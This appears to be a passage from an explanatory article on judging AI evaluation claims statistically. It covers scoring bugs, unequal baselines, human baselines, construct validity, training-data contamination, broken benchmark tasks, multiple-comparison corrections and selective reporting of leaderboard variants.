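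The same reasoning can lead people to reject a true result. Jaynes and his student G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of signal analysis that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. Colleagues did not believe it at first, though Jaynes thought they would have believed a 50% improvement at once. They accepted it after Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away the software so that doubters could try it on their own data.

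### How far does this apply to evaluation bugs?

A t of 32 rules out chance in an AI evaluation, just as 25.8 standard deviations did in the Stewart telepathy case, and we again have to compare the other explanations by their prior probabilities and their fit to the data. The main difference is that better AI systems, unlike telepaths, are common. A bug is therefore not much more probable beforehand than a real improvement, and the size of the lead matters more than the size of t.

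Suppose that 5% of evaluations contain a serious scoring bug, and that the probabilities of two possible results on 100,000 items are as follows:

| Result | Probability without a bug | Probability with a bug | Chance that there is a bug, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of about 4 points | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Lead of more than 40 points | 0.1% | 20% | 91% |

The inputs are guesses, but they show why the same evaluation could be convincing with a t of 32 and suspect with a t above 100. Bugs often produce enormous leads, such as the 66-point lead in the earlier formatting-fault example. Real improvements that large are rarer, at least between systems of the same generation. If the new system is several generations ahead, a 40-point lead may be quite likely without a bug, so there is little reason to suspect one.

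The 2% is too reassuring if an LLM judge did the scoring, because mild bias is far more common than serious bugs. All eight judges in Ansari's study favoured their own answers. If the judge is related to the new system, some bias is likely, so it is important to use human labels to measure how much of the 4 points it accounts for.

Evaluators can also check for a suspected bug much more easily than anyone could check Soal's cards, because they can save the outputs and score them again. Suppose an independent rescoring would expose 90% of serious bugs. If the 40-point lead remains after one rescoring, the probability of a bug falls from 91% to 51%. If it remains after a second rescoring that would catch 90% of the remaining bugs, the probability falls to about 10%.

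## Was the baseline a fair comparison?

The null hypothesis of a paired test is that the new system has the same true average score as this baseline, run with this setup. If a careless setup lowers the baseline's scores, t rises just as it would if the new system had improved.

Suppose that in the running example, a limit on answer length cut off the baseline on 50 items it would otherwise have got right, and the new system got 40 of these right. With a higher limit, the baseline would score 67% and lead by a point, and t would be −0.9 instead of 3.2. With 100,000 items in the same proportions, t would change from 32 to −8.8. The 32 would still be correct for the baseline with the low limit, and rerunning the evaluation with that limit would reproduce it.

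### How comparisons become unequal

An unequal comparison can still answer a practical question, provided the inequality will also exist in use:

| Problem with the baseline | What matching requires | When the unequal comparison is still useful |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned prompt or settings | Equal effort on tuning each system, using items kept out of the test | Users will type plain questions into either system |
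| Less computing or fewer attempts | The same budget per item in tokens, money or time | The baseline's supplier does not sell a larger budget |
| Wrong answer extraction | A method that reads both systems' formats, and a check by hand of answers marked wrong | The buyer's software accepts only one format |
| Older model version | The newest version available at the time of the test | An organisation is deciding whether to upgrade from that version |
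| Different harness | The same harness for both, or the best available for each | A buyer is choosing between finished products |

Running two systems with the same settings can still be unfair, because a setting such as temperature may suit one model better than the other. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied the temperature for nine models on three mathematics tests and found that accuracy could change by up to 15 points. They recommend tuning such settings separately for each model. But developers usually tune their own system more than the baseline, which gives it an advantage.

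The research group Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, because the test has only 198 questions and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Still, a researcher who compared the best result with the worst would find a 6-point gap, even though both came from the same model.

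Extra attempts can have a much larger effect. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any programming problem on each attempt, and automatic tests can recognise a correct solution. With five attempts it solves 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of problems. On 1,000 problems, comparing five attempts with one would give a t of about 28, even though both scores come from the same model. A company with such tests may well want the five-attempt score, but it could also give the baseline five attempts.

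Some faults arise before an answer reaches the scoring program. Many evaluators run open-weight models through outside companies' servers, and Epoch AI found that some of these servers returned errors, empty responses or answers that stopped too early. One server did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If only the baseline runs through a faulty service, the paired difference includes the effect of the fault.

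For agents, the harness matters more than the prompt alone. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current AI can do. Customising the harness for each model makes direct comparisons harder, and developers may fit it to the benchmark.

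### Published gains that shrank

In early 2025, several teams further trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10% to 15% on three mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models with the same software and hardware, averaging ten runs on the smaller tests. On the 2024 AIME exam, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model.

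An exam of 30 problems is too small to rule out a gain of a few points. But on the larger OlympiadBench, where the developers had also reported strong gains, the differences were only −0.6 to +1.3 points. Of the models trained from this baseline, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests, including a rise to 37.0% on AIME.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had understated the starting model's accuracy. They suggest several causes, including unsuitable temperatures, low output limits and poor extraction of answers. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training with random rewards. The paper's starting score was about 49%, but Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3% for the same model. With that score as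 the baseline, the gain would be only about 6 points.

That calculation mixes two evaluation setups, and the better setup might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not rerun the trained models, so they cannot determine how large the true gains were. They did show that the original comparisons were too weak to establish the claimed gains in reasoning ability. Some trained models scored lower than their own starting models did under the better setup, so better prompts and settings alone could have produced gains at least as large.

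*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) provides a more conclusive case. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). Several papers had reported that "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two, worked better.

Many of these papers used SFT baselines affected by two software bugs. When a batch of examples is too large for a computer's memory, training software processes it in pieces and adds up the corrections to the model. A bug in the widely used library DeepSpeed passed on the corrections from only the first piece. Another bug gave every piece equal weight, regardless of how many tokens it contained. The mixed-policy methods ran on software without the DeepSpeed bug, so that bug weakened only the baseline.

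Fixing both bugs raised the SFT baseline's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. Separately written software gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the fixes were right. The 5.7-point improvement is about 12 standard errors, based on the variation between three training runs of each version. Retraining the faulty baseline with new random seeds would therefore have kept producing the same false conclusion.

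With reinforcement learning added, the corrected pipeline averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, against 53.2% for the best published mixed-policy method. A version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 also beat the mixed-policy methods on mathematics while using less compute. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, the full pipeline led 43.7% to 21.5%.

The Llama comparison is not fully matched, because the earlier papers used a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues also took most of the rival methods' scores from the original papers. When they reran two of the methods, one of them, LUFFY, scored 46.3% instead of its published 50.1%, so using the published figures was the more cautious choice. One mixed-policy method, SRFT, was still ahead on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%.

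SRFT's own baseline had a different problem, poor tuning. Its developers trained it with a learning rate (the size of each correction to the model) one-tenth of that in other papers. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced the developers' settings, SRFT led the SFT baseline by 7.6 points, but the lead fell to 2.1 points with the other papers' settings.

### When the baseline is people

"Human performance" can mean almost anything from the average of a few online volunteers to the best work of a team of specialists, and the choice of baseline can change the result. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that, on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, leading models appeared to be more accurate than the human crowd but were significantly less accurate than a group of experts.

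A human baseline also depends on people's time, tools and pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. It warns that people who lack time, tools or strong incentives may set too low a baseline, which would overstate the risk from a model. In an advertisement, the same mistake would overstate the product's ability.

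Small payments may have only a small effect on accuracy. *ChatBench* (2025) ran two pilot studies in which people answered questions alone or with a chatbot. The second pilot paid a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer, up to $1.30, on top of the basic $5. Average accuracy on mathematics was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is too low because the comparisons were not independent.

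A paired test also needs a human score on every item it includes. If each person answered only some of the items, the analyst can average the human scores on each item, but must then account for the same person's scores appearing on many items. If people saw an easier selection of items than the AI system did, the analyst should use only the items that both answered.

### Professional forecasters against bots

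Metaculus runs a tournament called FutureEval that meets many of these requirements. In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the ten best bots, which are automated forecasting systems built on language models. For each question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals 75%, the score is 100 × ln(0.8) = −22. This equals the difference between the two teams' logarithmic scores, so a t-test on its average is a paired t-test.

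*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value corresponds to a t of only about 0.08, so the standard error was about 3.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from the bots being about 6.5 points behind to about 6 points ahead. This is a statistical tie, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. Even if they were, a test would need about ten times as many questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 3 points of each other. The interval does rule out a gap as large as the 20 points by which the professionals beat older bots in the second quarter of 2025.

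In the spring 2026 round of the tournament, Metaculus chose the bot team by its results on questions that the professionals did not answer. Choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would have partly rewarded luck and given the bot team an unfair advantage. Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. But the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half. The comparison is a reasonable test of whether bots can replace a professional team working in its normal way, but it doesn't show how the two would compare with equal time.

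In that round, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but their average lead was only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were larger. The t-test showed no significant difference, but a sign test would have given a p-value of about 0.01 in the professionals' favour.

The choice of teams also matters. Wilson reports that in the summer round, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals, while a team of the top ten bots scored 0.26 below. In a ranking of individuals, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

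### What a second baseline adds

Testing on more items gives a more precise estimate of the lead over one baseline, but it doesn't show how the new system compares with anything else. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%. That gain is about 45 standard errors, counting only the variation between runs. Yet the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which its developer had already released, scored 82.9%. That version would have been the better choice for problems like these, though Oat-Zero scored higher on the 2024 AIME exam, 28.0% to 15.7%.

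A very simple baseline can be just as informative. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. On some of the benchmark's questions, forecasters see the current price in a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price and none was demonstrably better. An AI system could therefore match the superforecasters on those questions by copying the price, without any forecasting skill.

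An ablation removes one part of the new system and compares the result with the complete system. Suppose the new system in the running example is the baseline plus a search tool and a longer prompt. If it scores 65.8% without the search tool, nearly all of its 4-point lead comes from something else. Testing only the complete system, even on a million items, could not show where the lead comes from.

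The random rewards in *Spurious Rewards* served a similar purpose, because they carried no information about which answers were right. Training with correct rewards raised the score by 28.8 points and training with random rewards raised it by 21.4, so about three quarters of the measured gain did not depend on rewarding right answers. Both gains were measured from the same low baseline score, so the 7.4-point difference between them does not depend on that score.

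Removing parts one at a time can mislead if one part can substitute for another. If a system can find a fact either by searching the web or by looking in its stored notes, removing either tool may change its score little, while removing both could lower it sharply. Testing every combination avoids this problem, and Limozin and colleagues did so with the two bugs. Fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised the average by 5.1 points, fixing only the other raised it by 0.8, and fixing both raised it by 5.7. The separate gains sum to 5.9, so testing each fix alone would have given almost the same answer in this case.

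## Do the scores measure the ability that the claim is about?

A system can have a higher average score than a fair baseline without being better at reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so researchers infer it from scores, much as psychologists infer a personality trait from a questionnaire. Construct validity is the degree to which the scores justify that inference. The idea dates from a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologist who later criticised tests against zero.

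Several steps separate the scores in the running example from a benefit to anybody:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The new system got 40 more of these 1,000 items right | Counting |
| It has a higher true average on items from the same source | The paired t-test |
| It has a higher average because it reasons better | Evidence of construct validity |
| It also reasons better on the tasks that users will give it | Tests on those tasks |
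| People get better results when they use it | Measurements of their results |

The t-test can support only the claims in the first two rows. Suppose a reader gives each of the last three claims a 70% chance of being true if the claims above it are true. The chance that all three are true is then at most 0.7³, or about 34%, whether t is 3 or 300.

### Why more items do not help

A reliable test gives similar results when researchers repeat it. A test can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose that a system's score depends both on how well it reasons and on how familiar it is with this style of problem. Then

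true lead = part due to reasoning + part due to familiarity

With 100,000 items, the 95% interval for the lead runs from 3.75 to 4.25 points, but the t-test applies only to the combined effect of reasoning and familiarity. Better reasoning could account for all 4 points. It is also possible that familiarity adds 6 points and that the new system loses 2 because it reasons worse than the baseline. More items from the same source would narrow the interval around 4 without making either explanation more likely.

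Separating the two parts requires different items. Suppose researchers write 1,000 new problems in an unfamiliar style, and the lead on these is 1 point, with a standard error of 1.26. That is 3 points smaller than the lead on the old problems. The standard error of the drop is √(0.126² + 1.26²) = 1.27, so t is 2.4. This is fair evidence that familiarity mattered, unless the new problems differ in difficulty in a way that also changes the lead. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 new problems, so adding another million old ones would barely reduce it.

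### Four kinds of evidence

Content validity concerns whether a test's items cover the important parts of the ability. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and it leaves out most of what people call reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want a clearer argument from anyone who uses it to support claims about logical reasoning.

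Convergent validity means different tests of the same ability agree. Discriminant validity means those tests agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates both with mathematics. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores predict scores on geography trivia as well as they predict FrontierMath scores, there is little reason to speak of a separate mathematical ability.

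For two systems, a few extra tests can distinguish between explanations that the original test cannot. The expected leads, in points, might be:

| Test | New system reasons better | New system is better at everything | New system trained on similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning test | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reasoning test in another format | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Geography questions | 0 | 4 | 0 |

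Predictive validity is how well scores predict performance elsewhere, such as how many of a system's answers a company's staff will accept next month. Buyers need this kind of evidence most, but it takes a lot of work to collect because somebody has to measure the later performance.

### What the makers of benchmarks report

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks shows how often such evidence is missing. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189 and a language model to narrow them to 522. From these, 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each. Some answers required judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

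Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only artificial ones. Of the benchmarks, 17.1% used random sampling as part of choosing their items, and 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks.

Some evidence of construct validity was offered by 53.4% of the papers, while 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

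The review makes eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability precisely and state what the test leaves out.
2. Control for other skills that the items demand, such as following a strict answer format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the weaknesses of any reused data.
5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items back.
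6. Report uncertainty and justify the number of items.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Argue explicitly that the test is a valid measure of the ability.

Error analysis is easy to add to a paired comparison. In the running example, someone could read the 160 items on which the systems disagreed. If most of the baseline's 100 losses came from ignoring a formatting instruction, the other system's lead is poor evidence about reasoning.

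The review describes what papers did but didn't test whether benchmarks that follow good practice predict performance better. It also omits benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences.

### An attempt to measure validity

Kearns, who co-wrote the review, tried to measure construct validity using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others. The rank correlation between tasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. High correlations support convergent validity, but correlations between nearly all the tasks weaken the evidence for discriminant validity. Model size explains part of the correlation, and adjusting for it reduced the average to 0.48.

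Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has three layers. A model's size influences a few hidden abilities, the abilities influence its scores, and each task adds an error of its own. In symbols,

B′ = L[w log n] + E

where B′ holds the scores (transformed to allow for lucky guesses and the 100% ceiling), n is the number of parameters in each model, w is the effect of size on each ability, L is the effect of each ability on each task, and E is the error. The errors also allow two models of the same size to have different abilities.

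A standard factor analysis of the untransformed scores found one dominant ability, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns regards this ability as a stand-in for size. In the new model, the three largest abilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns interprets them as something like simple parsing, intuition about meaning, and multi-step reasoning. But a version that used the transformed scores without any information about size gave almost the same percentages (41%, 37% and 14%). So the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant ability, rather than the adjustment for size.

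Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, fitting the model to the lowest 80% of scores on it and predicting the top 20%. The new model had a smaller error than the main alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the alternative. The thesis gives a p-value of 0.637 for this difference, but it used an unpaired test even though both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. Pairing the published errors gives a t of 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. A single task accounts for 70% of the average advantage.

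The number of models also overstates the evidence, because many are variants of one another. An earlier analysis of the same leaderboard cut 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing redundant ones. Kearns's method is useful for checking whether a set of benchmarks measures separate abilities, but it has not yet shown that one of those abilities is reasoning. All 19 tasks were also multiple-choice puzzles, which are very unlike most real work.

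### Test items in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test items or close copies of them. The resulting lead is real, but it is not evidence of a general ability. The same is true of a lead on the hypothetical coding benchmark copied from a tutorial website.

Developers try to remove copied test items from training data, mostly by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem in different words. The search covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample from the first stage. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and of 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site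 CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half, trained models on duplicates of one half and tested them on both. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. They estimated that duplicates make up 4 in 10,000 items in real data, and at that rate scores on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on items that resembled the test but were not duplicates barely changed the scores.

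Researchers often hold back some items from a benchmark and treat success on them as proof of a general ability. This result shows how that safeguard can fail. The held-back items came from the same source as the others, so the gain carried over to them. With 1,000 held-back items and the running example's disagreement rate, a 10-point gain would give a t of about 8.

Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow because they mostly did not extend to related benchmarks. The evidence for this is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test of detective stories and so was unlikely to show an improvement. The researchers also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the gain of 10 to 11 points shows what realistic contamination could do, not how much it inflated Olmo's actual score. Much of the effect would cancel in a comparison of two systems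 trained on the same duplicates.

Contamination can also help a system pass faulty items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them were flawed, usually because the tests rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. In one task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2 solved it after recalling, in its written reasoning, that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. An equally good fix that used another name for the setting would have failed.

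OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to those tasks, but not how much this raised each model's score. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. If the estimate is right, a system that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks.

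Keeping the items secret is a stronger defence. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which the owners of unpublished datasets supply tests, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the tests. Developers never see the data, and NIST plans to publish measures of uncertainty with the scores. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from only one model. Secrecy stops developers from training on the items, but a model may still have trained on similar material. Secrecy also does not make a test representative. According to NIST's *FAQs*, users should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

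### From passing tests to useful software

Programming offers some of the best evidence on the last steps, because people can check whether code that passes a test is useful. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide what goes into the software, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had once accepted, and approved 68% of them. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. The adjusted approval rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, so t is about 9.

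The fixes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The models' ranking would stay the same if each lost the same share of its points, but GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure.

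Useful code still has to reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the website GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

| Measure of output | Increase |
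|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of software | 30% |

In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

Coding benchmarks could still be valid despite these figures. A system could be much better at programming, in line with its scores, and make only a modest difference to the final product. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the time needed to produce a release, and the other stages take 60% and cannot overlap with it. Even if writing code took no time, the rate of releases would rise by only 1/0.6 − 1, or 67%.

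The study compares developers before and after they adopt AI, not one AI system with another. Adopters may differ from other developers in ways that matching does not account for, and the study covers mainly public projects. The low use of new apps may mean that many are poor or that users have not found them yet, and the data cannot show which.

### Do rankings carry over?

A defender of benchmarks can still argue that the system that does better on one test usually does better on the next, because contamination and easy items may inflate every system's scores without changing the ranking. Good evidence supports this when the tests are similar and the gaps between systems are wide.

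*Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 science questions with several wordings of the instructions. In 93 pairs of models, one had a well-established lead. With four new wordings, the order stayed the same in 92 of those pairs. A ranking of all 15 models was much less stable, because it also includes the close pairs. The questions stayed the same throughout, so the study gives no evidence about new test sets.

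*Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) addresses that question more directly. Seven models added logging statements, which record what a program is doing, to code in six programming-language ecosystems. The same two models were the top two in every ecosystem, but the scores and the order of the other five varied.

Across less similar tests, the order changes more often. Kearns's average rank correlation of 0.64 implies that two models picked at random would finish in the same order on two tasks about 73% of the time, if scores roughly follow a bell curve. This falls to 54% for the least similar pair of tasks and rises to about 89% for the most similar. These averages include many pairs of very unequal models, so two closely matched models would keep the same order less often.

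Top systems now often score this close together. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the top systems' scores had bunched together. A half-point gap on one such benchmark is weak evidence of how the systems would rank on another.

Rankings can also be unreliable at the top, where buyers need them most. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' ranks on tests of common sense with their ranks on practical language tasks. A model's two ranks typically differed by six or seven places, and the top three on one list were seldom the top three on the other. Many of the models were small and dated from 2022 to 2024, so the differences may not be the same for today's leading systems.

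An older example shows how a ranking can reverse for reasons unrelated to ability. Coreference resolution means working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) reports that the system LinkAppend beat another, LingMess, on four of five unfamiliar datasets but scored lower on the fifth, a collection of literary texts (64.3 against 65.5). The datasets define coreference differently, so a system that had learned its training data's definition less thoroughly could score higher on a dataset that uses another definition.

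A stable ranking is not enough to show that a system "reasons better", because larger models tend to score higher on tests of almost anything. A buyer may not care why the ranking holds, as long as it holds on the buyer's own tasks.

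## What changes when many comparisons are run and only some are reported?

A leaderboard of ten systems allows 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally good, each comparison would have a 5% chance of being significant at the usual threshold, so on average about two would be. A reader who saw only those two would think the evidence for a difference was stronger than it is.

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For m independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, it is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 26% for six tests and 64% for 20.

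### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

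The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. To keep this rate at or below 5%, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest of m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, and counts the k smallest as significant. Its guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related.

Suppose that five comparisons give these p-values:

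| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Four results are significant without correction, three with Benjamini-Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni.

The choice of correction matters more when there are many tests. In the earlier example of a laboratory trying 900 useless changes and 100 useful ones, 80 useful and 45 useless changes passed without correction. Benjamini-Hochberg would pass about 39 useful changes and two useless ones. Bonferroni would pass only about 10 useful changes and almost never a useless one, and Holm would pass few more useful changes than Bonferroni. A laboratory choosing changes to investigate further would probably prefer Benjamini-Hochberg,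 while a company making a public claim should use Holm.

### Several systems on the same items

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired test to any number of systems. The model behind it is

score = overall average + system effect + item effect + noise

A repeated-measures analysis of variance removes the item effects, then divides the variation between systems by the remaining noise to get a statistic called F. With two systems, F equals t², which is about 10.1 in the running example. With more systems, it tests whether they are all equally good.

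Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Uncorrected tests on the six pairs gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of the simulations. This is below the 26% expected if the tests were independent, because each model appears in three of the six pairs. The rate was 4.2% with the Bonferroni correction and 5.2% with the single F-test.

A significant F doesn't show which systems differ, so Mandujano Reyes recommends following it with corrected pairwise tests. The correction is needed because if three systems are equally good and a fourth is far worse, F will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected tests among the three equal systems will produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time.

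The study also compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, since a second reasonable method gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

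That second method was a mixed model with effects for subjects and questions. An analyst would need to add an effect for each combination of system and subject to allow for one system being better at law and another at physics.

Missing item-level scores can affect which differences are significant as much as the correction for multiple comparisons does. *evalci* reanalyses nine models' published scores on 14,042 MMLU questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. These tests were unpaired because the item-level scores were not public. If the models' scores had a typical correlation of 0.5, a paired test would probably have found all three gaps significant even after the correction.

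### Why a very large t survives

The Bonferroni threshold for t rises very slowly with the number of tests:

| Number of tests | t needed in a large sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 15 | 2.94 |
| 36 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.57 |

The running example's t of 3.18 would no longer be significant if it were one of 36 comparisons, while a t of 32 would still be significant if it were one of a billion. Multiple testing is therefore a serious objection to a modest t-statistic, but it cannot explain a very large one.

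This holds only when the tests differ by chance. Researchers can also choose the prompt, judge, metric or model variant that gives the best result, and those choices can change the expected gap itself. If a result varies between K equally valid versions with a standard deviation of σ, publishing the best version inflates it on average by

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

The first factor is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.35 for seven and about 2.0 for 27.

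Suppose two systems are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies from one judge to another with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example of a ceiling on t. A developer who tries seven judges and reports only the most favourable result will report an average lead of 1.35 × 3, or about 4 points. On 100,000 items, that lead gives a t of about 32. A Bonferroni correction for seven tests raises the threshold only to 2.69, so the lead would still count as significant.

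By contrast, a developer who uses one unbiased judge and reports the best result from seven fresh sets of items will get an average t of only 1.35, no matter how large the sets are.

Deliberate selection can even reverse a result. Messing cites a 2025 study of research that uses language models to label data. It found that choosing the model and prompt adversarially could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

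### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, where people's votes determine each model's rating. Developers could test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that also submits models.

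*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment meant to show that chance alone could help a developer. Two identical copies of a Cohere model were submitted to LMArena and scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really disagree. The difference is well within chance, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from chance. With margins of about 20 points, publishing the higher of two scores would add about 6 points on average.

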